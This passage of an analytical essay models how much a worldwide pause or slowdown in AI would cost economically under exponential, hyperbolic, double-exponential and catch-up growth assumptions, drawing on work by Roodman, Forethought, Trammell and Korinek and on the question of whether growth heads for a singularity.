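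The copying objection is strong when one country slows down alone, but it doesn't apply to a worldwide slowdown. If the whole world is a year late, no country is still on the original schedule for others to copy from. In this respect, the country comparison understates the loss from a delay that everybody adopts.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with milder growth. It compares poor countries to a cyclist thirty seconds behind the leader. The distance between them is constant on flat road but grows when the leader starts downhill, even though the gap is still thirty seconds. In the central scenario, growth under full automation settles at 18% a year and poor countries adopt AI ten years late. By the end of a 25-year window, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

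If growth then stays at 18%, the gap stays fivefold, as the exponential benchmark predicts, because ten years of 18% growth multiplies output by 5.2. The essay also lists a future called "the singularity", in which growth keeps accelerating and the gap widens explosively, but sets it aside as too hard to think about. In that future, early differences between countries might last indefinitely, or they might stop mattering because everyone had plenty.

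### Where the equation stops fitting

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects output to become infinite, and Forethought doubts that anyone does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on AI systems that help to build better AI systems. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the best-known date for a singularity, projecting that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They apparently meant the date, which passed last month, as a joke.

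The usual reading is that the infinity marks where the model breaks down. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that singularities never occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Sornette and Cauwels consider the breakdown the most informative part of the model, because a price on a hyperbolic path must change course by the singularity date, and in practice does so slightly earlier. As an example, they cite a warning, published in June 2005, that the US housing market would change radically by mid-2006.

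Roodman gives a more mundane reason why the infinity can't be right. The growth model uses calculus, so it assumes that innovation happens in infinitely many infinitely small steps, each of which spreads around the world at once, but real inventions take time to make and adopt. If the same model is run in steps of any fixed length, the numbers become enormous but never infinite.

Forethought's essay on intelligence explosions states this as a theorem. Each round of improvement, in which one AI system helps to produce the next, takes some time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the gains per round. A singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, which the essay considers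 very unlikely. The essay is about AI capability, not economic output, but factories and power stations also take time to build, probably more than a round of AI improvement does.

A minimum time per round does not make the loss from delay small. If each round multiplies the economy by the same factor, growth settles down to an exponential path, and a delay leaves a constant ratio again. The ratio depends on how fast that path is. With output doubling every year, a one-year delay leaves the economy half as large as it would have been. With output doubling every month, it leaves the economy 4,096 times smaller. (Forethought's essay on countries thinks that, at the limits of technology, the economy might double in a matter of weeks.)

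The ratio between the punctual and delayed economies can pass every bound without a singularity, as long as the growth rate rises without limit. This happens if each round of growth takes a fixed time but multiplies the economy by a larger factor than the last, with no limit on how large the factor becomes. Every amount up to any chosen date is then finite, so one can at least compare policies over a century or a millennium.

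The gap is already large while the equation might still be accurate, which is the best reply to people who dismiss the hyperbola because infinity is impossible. Roodman says of a future economic explosion, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) makes the general point that such a model can describe growth precisely over a limited interval even if it fails outside it. Forethought adds that a hyperbola that holds only briefly might still cover a huge range of capability.

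Roodman's projection extends the historical trend to a singularity in 2047. By the start of 2046, still a year before the singularity, world output is $30.7 quadrillion a year. A world running one year late would be producing about $9 quadrillion a year at that point. The difference is roughly 300 times world output in 2019.

The strength of the reply depends on when the equation fails. In the worked case with T = 20, the accumulated loss is 9.5 years of today's output if the count stops five years before T, 122 years if it stops one year before, and 1,602 if it stops five weeks before. Over 90% of that last figure comes from the final eleven months of the count. A finite estimate from this curve therefore depends heavily on the stopping date, and the loss is infinite only if the equation holds all the way to T, which almost nobody believes.

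These sums also leave out what happens once the equation no longer applies. If output then levels off at a ceiling, the delayed economy catches up and the total is finite again, but the delayed economy stays behind if growth continues at a steady high rate.

A worse possibility is that the explosion ends in a collapse. At the end of the technical paper, Roodman adds natural resources to the model and lets economic activity deplete them. Output shoots up as before, resources plummet, and output falls to zero. A delayed economy in that simulation would be poorer on the way up and richer for a while after the original had collapsed. Both economies would go through the same boom, so once both had collapsed, the delayed one would be ahead in total output by exactly D years of today's output, which it produced while growth was paused.

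## The case that only AI's contribution is delayed while ordinary growth continues

The logistic and hyperbolic examples hold output at today's level until the delay ends. But during an AI slowdown, farms, factories and hospitals would go on improving in the usual ways, and people would keep the AI systems they already had. On a third view, ordinary growth continues and only the extra growth from AI arrives D years late.

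Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. Growth averages 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% if AI remains a tool that people operate, and 5.8% if autonomous AI agents can replace workers and researchers. In this simulation, a slowdown that held back only the agents would delay 3.8 percentage points of annual growth, while the economy continued to grow by 2% a year.

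### A model of countries that adopt AI late

The most complete model of this kind describes poor countries that adopt AI late, rather than deliberate pauses. It appears in the technical note *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), which sets out the mathematics behind Coefficient Giving's essay on the subject.

The lag arises because firms automate a task only once a machine is cheaper than a worker. Machines are more expensive to finance and run where interest rates are high, electricity is unreliable and engineers are scarce, and they save less money where wages are low. As machine costs fall around the world, every task eventually becomes worth automating in poor countries, but later than in rich ones. If the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times as high in a poor country as in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is 3 × log₂(10), or about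 ten years.

Latham-Proença's mathematics also applies to a pause, because the model compares two paths for the same poor country, not a poor country with a rich one. The AI boost arrives immediately on one path and D years later on the other. Both paths start from the same income and have the same ordinary growth. The comparison doesn't depend on which economy it is or why the boost is late, so the economy could be the whole world and the reason could be a treaty. If a pause stopped machine costs from falling for D years, and they then fell as before, machines would take over each task D years late.

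The country model's explanation of the lag doesn't apply to a pause. In that model, faster technical progress shortens the lag because machine costs fall far enough sooner, whereas a two-year pause lasts two years however fast the technology was moving. Some of the objections that Coefficient Giving answers also become irrelevant. Poor countries might catch up by selling more to booming rich ones, or heavy regulation in rich countries might let poor ones adopt AI sooner, but neither could help if the whole world slowed down together.

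D is still the delay to the economic effects, which can differ from the delay to the technology. For example, Bayesian Investor models a two-year pause that slows progress in AI capabilities by a factor of five, but expects robots' effect on the economy to grow roughly as it would have without the pause.

### From automated tasks to faster growth

In Latham-Proença's model, the economy is a long list of necessary tasks, some of which machines do and some of which people do. Let u(t) be the share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over by year t. With a takeoff of 15 years,

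u(t) = (σ(0.4t − 3) − σ(−3)) / (σ(3) − σ(−3)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is an S-curve, adjusted to start at exactly zero and finish at exactly one. Machines have taken over 24% of the tasks by year 5, half by the middle of year 8 and 76% by year 10. The 15-year length is a loose guess. Software and AI research might change within a few years, but power stations, factories and regulation would take perhaps another decade.

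The S-curve describes the share of tasks, not output. When the share stops rising, output keeps growing at its new, higher rate, whereas output on the logistic path levels off.

Growth rises with automation according to

growth + 5% = 7% × (23/7)^u

The 5% is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Growth is the ordinary 2% at u = 0, 7.7% halfway through the automation, and 18% at u = 1, so most of the acceleration comes late. Adding machines brings diminishing returns as long as people still have to do some of the work. The formula is a convenient curve between two chosen end points, as the note acknowledges.

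The 18% comes from economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulation of full automation. In it, a dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, and people end up investing 56% of output. That investment adds 28% to the stock of machinery each year while 10% wears out, so the stock grows by 18%. Latham-Proença does not present the number as an empirical estimate or a precise forecast. Scarce land, energy or materials could make it much lower, and automated research could make it higher.

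### The log-gap formula

Let b(t) be the AI growth boost, the part of the yearly growth rate that is due to AI. If ordinary growth is g, the original path grows at g + b(t) and the delayed path at g + b(t − D). Ordinary growth is the same on both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Adding up what remains from today to year t gives

ln(original / delayed) = ∫ b(s) ds, for s from t − D to t

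By year t, the original path has received all of the boost up to t, but the delayed path has received only what the original had by t − D. The gap between their logarithms is therefore the original path's boost summed over the last D years. Similarly, if two employees start on the same salary and get the same percentage pay rises, but one gets each rise a year later, the gap between their salaries at any moment comes from the rises the first employee got in the last twelve months.

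The log gap changes at the rate b(t) − b(t − D), so it widens while the boost is rising. Once the boost has been constant for D years, the log gap is the final boost multiplied by D.

This produces the fivefold gap in Coefficient Giving's central scenario. The final boost is 18% minus 2%, or 16 percentage points, so a ten-year lag gives a log gap of 1.6, and e^1.6 = 4.95. The window ends in year 25 because the gap reaches this size then, ten years after the takeoff ends.

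### The central case in dollars

The calculation covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, with an average income of $4,200 and ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. At a discount rate of 4%, the income these people miss over 25 years has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of what the world produces in a year.

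The $42.6 trillion figure is the value of cutting a ten-year lag to nine years, so it would be a mistake to use it as the price of a one-year pause, even for these countries. An economy that is ten years late has only just finished its takeoff when the window closes, so arriving a year earlier gains it relatively little within the window. An economy with no lag has been growing at full speed for ten years by then, so it loses far more from a one-year delay. With the same settings, the first year of lag costs roughly $250 trillion, about six times as much as the tenth.

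The choice of window matters just as much. After the takeoff these countries grow by 18.5% a year, above the 4% discount rate, so each year adds more to the total than the one before. The final year accounts for about a sixth of the $1.2 quadrillion, and the total would grow without limit if this growth continued and the window had no end.

For a one-year delay with the same final boost of 16 points, the log gap levels off at 0.16, which leaves the delayed economy permanently 1 − e^(−0.16) = 14.8% smaller than it would have been. The gap takes 16 years to reach that size. It is 0.1% after one year, 2% after five and 9% after ten, so anyone who judged the pause by its first few years would miss most of the eventual loss.

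### Plateau, fade, singularity and convergence

Latham-Proença stops counting at year 25 and sketches four ways growth might continue after that. In the first, the *plateau*, growth stays high on both paths and the gap between them stops changing, because both now receive the full boost.

In the *fade*, the boost is temporary. The delayed economy receives the boost at the strength it had D years earlier, so for a while it grows faster than the original, and the gap closes. Both paths end up at the same higher level and keep growing at the ordinary rate. The note derives this for a boost with a finite total, but the gap also closes if the boost merely shrinks towards zero. A boost that falls from 10% in year 10 to 1% in year 100, 0.1% in year 1,000 and so on has an unlimited total, but the amount it adds in any single year still shrinks towards zero.

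In one mainstream forecast, AI's boost to growth mostly fades. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then shrink as businesses run out of profitable new uses. A lasting boost of just under 0.04 points remains because the industries that use AI most also grow fastest.

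If all of this happened a year late, output would never be more than about 0.2% below its original path, and the gap would later shrink to less than 0.04%. The yearly gaps add up to about one year of AI's final contribution to the level of output, just as a year's delay to growth with a ceiling loses one year of output at the ceiling. By 2075 that contribution is 3.7%, so the delay would have lost about two weeks of output in total.

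In the *singularity*, the boost keeps rising and so does the gap. If the boost rises without limit, the gap does too, but it becomes infinite by a finite date only if the boost adds up to infinity by then, as it does on a hyperbolic path. If AI's boost to the growth rate instead rose by one percentage point every year forever, a one-year delay would leave the economy 39% smaller in year 50, and the gap would still be finite at every date.

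The formula fits a hyperbolic path badly, though, because it ties AI's boost to the date, whereas hyperbolic growth depends on the size of the economy. With a scale exponent of 1 and a singularity 20 years away, output starts out growing at 5% a year. Suppose a one-year delay reduces growth to 2% for that year instead of stopping it. The economy then begins its hyperbolic path 2% larger and reaches the singularity 19.6 years later, so the singularity comes 0.6 years late instead of one. The gap in output between the delayed and original paths still becomes infinite, but ordinary growth has made up 40% of the delay.

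The fourth future, *convergence*, is the most attractive because the gap closes while growth is still high. The formula cannot produce it, because the gap narrows only when b(t) is smaller than b(t − D), which requires the boost to be falling. With a steady boost, something else would have to make the delayed economy grow faster than the original.

Latham-Proença thinks the extra growth in poor countries would have to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free. He doubts this would be enough, because the gains from automation come largely from expensive machines. After a worldwide pause there would be no leader to copy from, so the extra growth would have to come from something that built up during the wait, such as cheaper chips or unused research. If the extra growth were one percentage point a year, the gap from a one-year delay would close in 16 years and the gap from a ten-year delay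 in 160.

The gap could also keep widening. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the Coefficient Giving essay, objected that many countries never completed earlier technological revolutions. The essay concedes that it is probably too optimistic to assume a poor country would follow the same curve ten years late. If the delayed boost levelled off at 15 percentage points instead of 16, the log gap would grow by 0.01 a year for ever, however short the original delay. Bayesian Investor similarly assumes that regulation after a pause would hold AI progress to half its unrestricted rate. On that assumption, AI revenue is 2.3 times higher without the pause in 2030 and 7.7 times higher in 2040.

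### Shifting the boost or the whole path

If the whole path is D years late, ordinary growth is late as well, and the log gap becomes

ln(original / delayed) = g × D + ∫ b(s) ds, for s from t − D to t

The two assumptions therefore always differ by g × D, which is 0.02 for a one-year delay at 2% ordinary growth. Whether this difference matters depends on the size of the boost.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, compares three scenarios with an economy that grows by 2% a year without AI. The table applies a one-year delay to each scenario, assuming that growth stays at its 2030 rate.

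| Scenario | Growth rate | Part due to AI | Gap if everything is a year late | Gap if only AI's part is a year late | How late output is in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2 months |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 3.4 points | 5.3% | 3.3% | 7.6 months |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 13.4 points | 14.3% | 12.5% | 10.4 months |

Modelling the slowdown as a shift of the whole path exaggerates the gap sixfold in the modest scenario, but by only about 14% in the extreme scenario, because almost all of the growth there comes from AI.

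The last column is the delay multiplied by AI's share of growth. That share rises during a takeoff, so the lag in output grows, and a simple time shift with this shorter delay as D would not fit the whole path. On Latham-Proença's path for a rich country, a one-year delay to the boost makes output less than six months late in year 5 and almost eleven months late from year 16, when the delay starts to behave like a pure shift.

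Most disagreement about the economic cost of a pause is therefore about how much AI would boost growth. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add tenths of a percentage point to growth, and that even in the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, AI experts forecast growth of only about 5% in 2050. It replies that people who expected a lot from AI have been right more often over the past five years, and that the lower forecasts don't assume full automation. That is a fair defence of a conditional scenario, but the estimated cost still depends mostly on full automation happening. If machines took over only three-quarters of today's human tasks, growth would reach 12.1% and a one-year delay would leave a gap of about 10%. If they took over half, growth would reach 7.7% and the gap would be about 5.5%. Coefficient Giving also concedes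 that its argument matters much less if robots can't do most physical work.

People who expect a small boost from AI can't consistently claim that a pause would be ruinous for growth. If the boost is large, continued ordinary growth reduces the loss only slightly. For a rich country on Latham-Proença's path, delaying only the boost by a year loses about 7.9 years of today's output over 25 years, discounted at 4%, compared with about 8.9 if all growth is delayed by a year.

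The choice between the two assumptions matters most in the long run if AI's boost fades. The gap then closes completely if only the boost is delayed, but the economy stays 2% smaller forever if the whole path is delayed.

Estimates that shift the whole growth path should therefore be reduced somewhat before anyone uses them to estimate the cost of a slowdown. Sytsma's median estimate is that bringing the takeoff of autonomous agents forward by one year is worth 60% of a year's GDP, at a discount rate of 8%. The method compares each year's output with the next year's, so it includes ordinary growth. Over the full 20 years, growth of 1.8% a year would be worth about 20% of a year's GDP by this method even if AI contributed nothing. As much as a third of the median may therefore be growth that a slowdown would not affect.

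## Whether growth is heading for a singularity

The loss from a delay depends mostly on how fast AI would make the economy grow, and the most extreme possibility is hyperbolic growth. The evidence on whether to expect it comes from economic history and from models of AI research. For thousands of years, the world economy grew faster as it grew larger, as hyperbolic growth requires. In some models of AI research, AI systems that improve their successors produce the same kind of growth within a few years.

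### Fitting a curve to world population

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They began by noting that exponential growth does not require people to interact. If two towns each grow at 2% a year, so does their combined population, even if their residents never meet. But people compete for land and food, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. If the copying has the larger effect, large populations grow faster than small ones and the curve is a hyperbola. Roodman, who reconstructed the method, thinks von Foerster and his colleagues probably chose the final date by rough estimation. With the date fixed, they could fit a straight line to the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time remaining, using 2,000 years of data.

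World population stopped following that curve soon after its publication. It reached 2 billion in 1927 and 4 billion in 1974, a doubling in 47 years. On a hyperbola with B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so population would have reached 8 billion by about 1998. It reached 8 billion in 2022, 48 years after reaching 4 billion.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, moved the date to 2052, give or take ten years. They derive the hyperbola from the logistic model, in which growth slows as the population nears the number that the Earth can support. They let this limit rise with the population, because people invent farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If the limit rises more than in proportion to the population, it moves away faster than the population approaches it, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

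Their data did not pin down the date well. Many combinations of date and exponent fitted about equally closely, so they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and checked how close the population figures came to a straight line on logarithmic scales. The later dates fitted the recent figures better. When they estimated the date from the fit instead, population gave 2078 and the two longest American stock indices gave 2067 and 2068. To improve the estimate, they added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. A formula with more adjustable parts will nearly always fit more closely, so the ten-year margin is less reliable than it looks.

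For world output they fitted the logarithm of GDP instead of GDP itself, which gives a different curve. If ln x rises in proportion to 1/(T − t), the growth rate rises with the square of ln x, whereas on a hyperbola it rises with a power of x. Output becomes infinite at T on both curves, but a good fit of this kind is evidence of rapid acceleration in general and only weak evidence of a hyperbola.

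Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970, some 80 years before the predicted singularity. Johansen and Sornette take this as a sign that the transition has already begun, since real systems smooth out the abrupt change that the mathematics predicts. That may be right, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because both accelerating growth and an end to the acceleration would confirm it.

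### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman's estimate is the most careful of the three. Roodman predicts each data point from the one before it, using the hyperbolic equation with a constant term and random shocks, rather than fitting one curve to all the data. The shocks carry forward, so a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly in the next. Roodman picks the parameters that make the whole observed sequence most probable under the model. This gives the B of 0.55 used in the earlier examples, with a standard error of 0.05.

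In half of the futures that the fitted model generates from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 (the 95% range for that median is 16 years either way). In the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about one in 10^69. These figures follow from the equation, which Roodman does not take literally.

Some of the ancient data are close to guesswork. The figure for 10,000 BCE multiplies 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and the population estimate could be wrong by 100%. Such errors have little effect on the projected date. Raising every observation by its margin of error moves the median explosion to 2043, and lowering every observation moves it to 2050. The choice of what to measure matters far more. The model puts the explosion in 2175 when fitted to population alone, and it works so badly when fitted to income per person that the median simulation explodes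 before 6600 BCE.

The estimated date of the singularity also depends on when the data end. Roodman's median estimate was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. Both are about three decades after the data ended.

### Growth that fell below the curve

A fairer test of Roodman's model is to fit it only to data from before a given date and compare its forecasts with what came next. Roodman finds that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than earlier history suggested. Since 1990 the forecasts have been too high. A singularity in 2047 would require growth of 9% by now, which is more than twice the actual rate.

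Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, agrees that growth was hyperbolic for most of history and has since left the curve. Nielsen tests this with the reciprocal of output. On a hyperbola with B = 1, the reciprocal falls in a straight line towards zero, so any departure shows up as a bend. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution did not speed up growth at all, and the economy moved onto slower paths shortly afterwards. That conflicts with Roodman's high percentiles for the nineteenth century. The move to slower paths is also hard to reconcile with Nielsen's claim that changing social conditions do not affect growth paths, since something must have caused it.

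For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The usual explanation for the slowdown is that this loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. The world average fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to the figures Roodman uses. If this is what ended the acceleration, AI could plausibly restart it, because a richer economy can always buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them. On this view, growth is hyperbolic when higher output can increase the number of minds, whether human or AI.

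I would be too quick, though, to treat the twentieth century as an interruption.

 

US income per person has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. If population were driving growth, income growth should have slowed as well. Roodman concedes that no theory explains this steadiness as naturally as the hyperbola explains the earlier acceleration. Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last. Within such a phase, a delay leaves a constant percentage gap between the delayed and original paths. But Hanson's extrapolation is still extreme, with output in the next phase doubling in days.

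### Automating production and automating research

The historical growth curve can't show whether AI would restore the feedback loop. That depends on which work AI takes over, as *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows by modelling the automation of production and research separately.

Suppose machines can do all production work, including building more machines, but never improve. Output then grows exponentially at the rate the machines can copy themselves, which may be very fast. If researchers also improve the machines at a steady rate, copying gets faster every year and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This double-exponential growth eventually overtakes any exponential curve, but output stays finite at every date. If a scarce input such as land earns 5% of all income, output instead settles into exponential growth at 20 times the rate of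 technical progress.

Automated research can do less or much more, depending on two parameters. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of technical progress by 2^λ, where λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the level of technology divides that rate by 2^β, because the easier discoveries come first. Once machines do the research, better technology means more output, more output buys more machines, and the number of researchers rises in step with technology. Then

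growth rate of technology ∝ (level of technology)^(λ − β)

This is a hyperbola with B = λ − β if λ is greater than β, and growth fades if λ is smaller. Trammell and Korinek collect estimates of the ratio, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion:

| Field | λ/β |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | about 1/3 |
| The same, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 |
| AI software | above 1 |
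| Semiconductors | about 5 |

With a ratio of 1/3, if AI automated research but not production, even steady growth would require a growing population. Given that, automation would raise the long-run rate of technical progress by half. It could still cause a large temporary surge. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months.

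Partly automating both activities makes an explosion easier. Suppose 1% more machinery raises output by α% and the pace of research by ξ%. A 1% improvement in technology raises output, which pays for more machinery, which raises output again, and the total comes to 1/(1 − α)%. Growth is hyperbolic if

ξ / (1 − α) > β

A β of 3 matches the economy-wide estimate if λ is 1. With that β, and with α and ξ both at 0.7, the left-hand side is 2.3, which is too low for an explosion. Raising α to 0.8 brings it to 3.5, which is high enough. But an economy that has only just crossed the threshold may still be far from a singularity. In this example the scale exponent for output is 0.1, so with growth at 5% a year the singularity is 200 years away.

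### A singularity within six years

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to a network of research fields, in which progress in one field speeds up work in others. For example, better chips help researchers improve software, which in turn helps chip designers. A second feedback loop runs through the economy, because research raises output and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

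A simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. Bottlenecks, meaning tasks that machines cannot yet do, don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough.

In the software loop, if a better algorithm halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Efficiency therefore takes the place of population in von Foerster's curve, and B is again λ − β. On a simple hyperbola, the time left before the singularity is 1/(B × the current growth rate). The computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, so efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 69% a year. At that rate, a singularity in six years corresponds to B = 0.24. With B = 0.05 it would take 29 years, with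 B = 0.01 it would take 144, and with B at zero or below it would never come. This calculation leaves out the other fields and the economic loop. Nobody can measure λ and β accurately enough to tell these cases apart, so the six years should be treated as an example of how fast the process could be.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration, about 65% for a loop through better chip technology, and about 80% for one through producing more chips. These odds are not an independent check, because they draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the four people behind the simulation. They are also odds of acceleration, a weaker outcome than a singularity.

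### How quickly research can go

The models behind these results assume that technology can advance at any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join its staff today. They have to find, install and test each improvement before they can start on the next.

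AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but do not shorten any of them. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. Trammell expects AI systems to be much better at this than people, since copies can share code and notes without years of training. But that would be a large one-off gain, and an explosion can continue only if the number of researchers who can usefully work at once keeps rising.

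Trammell's model has three possible outcomes. If that number rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the explosion happens as the standard models predict. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly than technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever. Past estimates of λ/β cannot show which outcome applies, because they are based on research teams of the size humans have formed.

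Under Forethought's theorem, a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so it also matters how quickly the rounds get shorter. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. If the rounds instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. A million of them take about 14 years, and a trillion take about 28.

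In practice, rounds of improvement differ widely in length. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, a better way of training models takes months to produce results, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. The quickest loops are also the most likely to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. Forethought therefore expects AI progress to move at its human pace at first, accelerate as machines shorten the rounds, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. If output followed the same course, the percentage gap from a delay would widen during the acceleration, hold steady during the fast exponential phase and close as output levelled off.

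### The double exponential

Growth can therefore outrun every exponential and still have no singularity. Forethought gives a general test for any equation of the form dx/dt = f(x). Rising by a small amount dx takes dx/f(x) years, so the whole climb to infinity takes

∫ dx / f(x), for x from x(0) to infinity

There is a singularity only if this is finite. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55, each tenfold rise in output takes 28% as long as the one before, so the times add up to a finite number. In between the exponential and the hyperbola is the equation

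dx/dt = a × x × ln x

Here the hundredth tenfold rise takes about a tenth as long as the tenth. The times shrink as slowly as the sequence one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, so their sum is infinite.

Such an equation might arise if the number of researchers grows with x and each becomes slightly more productive, in proportion to ln x, from having more colleagues to learn from. Roodman recounts that Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology also produces double-exponential growth, while Michael Kremer's 1993 adaptation of it can produce a singularity. The two models describe people and ideas in much the same way but differ in the form of their equations.

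To solve the in-between equation, divide both sides by x. The growth rate of x is a × ln x, so ln x itself grows at the constant rate a:

ln x(t) = ln x(0) × e^(at)

With a delay of D years, the log gap is

ln(original / delayed) = ln x(t) × (1 − e^(−aD))

Under steady exponential growth, a delay reduces output by a fixed percentage. Here it reduces the logarithm of output by a fixed percentage, so the delayed economy's output always has about the same percentage fewer digits. The gap in digits grows without limit as output grows, but it is finite at every date.

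The table compares this curve with the hyperbola from the earlier example, with T = 20, B = 0.55 and a one-year delay. Setting a = 0.05 and ln x(0) = 1.82 makes both economies start with growth of 9.1% a year and the same initial acceleration. (Today's output cannot be 1 in this equation, because ln 1 is zero and the economy would never grow.)

| Years from now | Growth rate, hyperbola | Growth rate, double exponential | Original ÷ delayed, hyperbola | Original ÷ delayed, double exponential |
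|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 36% | 19% | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 19 | 182% | 24% | 3.5 | 1.26 |
| 40 | – | 67% | – | 1.9 |
| 80 | – | 496% | – | 127 |

The two curves are nearly identical for five years but completely different after nineteen. On the double exponential, output reaches about 111,000 times today's level by year 40, and a one-year delay only about halves it. On the hyperbola, the same delay already reduces output by a factor of 78 when undelayed output is 15,000 times today's. By year 80, the double exponential implies output 10^42 times today's, which physical limits would have prevented long before. The gap between delayed and undelayed output on the double exponential has no upper limit, but at this value of a it is fairly modest over any plausible range of output.

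### Telling the curves apart

It would take years of output statistics to distinguish these paths. The reciprocal of the growth rate stays constant under exponential growth, while on a hyperbola it falls by B every year and reaches zero at T. On the double exponential it falls by a fixed percentage a year and never reaches zero. In the example, it starts at 11 on both the hyperbola and the double exponential. After five years it is 8.3 on the hyperbola and 8.6 on the double exponential, a difference that a single recession could hide. After fifteen years it is 2.8 on the hyperbola and 5.2 on the double exponential, and the difference would be obvious.

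One could also check whether B stays constant as the economy grows. If growth follows the double exponential, measured B would fall from 0.55 today to 0.33 in year 10 and 0.20 in year 20. But B may be hard to measure precisely over such a short period, since Roodman used twelve thousand years of data to get a standard error of 0.05.

Even perfect measurements over a limited period could not settle whether growth is heading for a singularity. Forethought gives the example of an AI capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, there would never be a singularity, even though it looks like the start of a hyperbola. Whether one occurs depends on how the capability grows over its whole future course, including at levels nobody has reached yet.

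The choice of measure can also mislead. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. METR, an AI evaluation group, tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and an infinite score would mean only that a system had become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. The loss from a delay depends on whether output or welfare reaches a singularity, which a singularity in software efficiency does not guarantee.

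Evidence about the mechanism could come sooner. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The size at which extra agents stop helping would show how far research can run in parallel, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit is rising. In the wider economy, evidence could come from the share of income that goes to workers, which has been roughly constant for most of the industrial era. Trammell and Korinek expect it to fall towards zero if machines become close substitutes for labour in general. A steep fall would suggest that the economy had begun to expand its workforce by investing output in machines, although it would not show whether growth was exponential or faster.

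The most direct evidence is the length of each round of AI improvement. Forethought proposes that governments consider requiring the leading companies to report it, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. If each round kept being shorter than the last by a steady fraction, a hyperbola would be a reasonable guide to growth for as long as that lasted. If the rounds stopped getting shorter at a few weeks, AI progress could still be extremely fast, but it would no longer be heading for a singularity at a finite date.

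## How high the ceiling is and what it does to the loss

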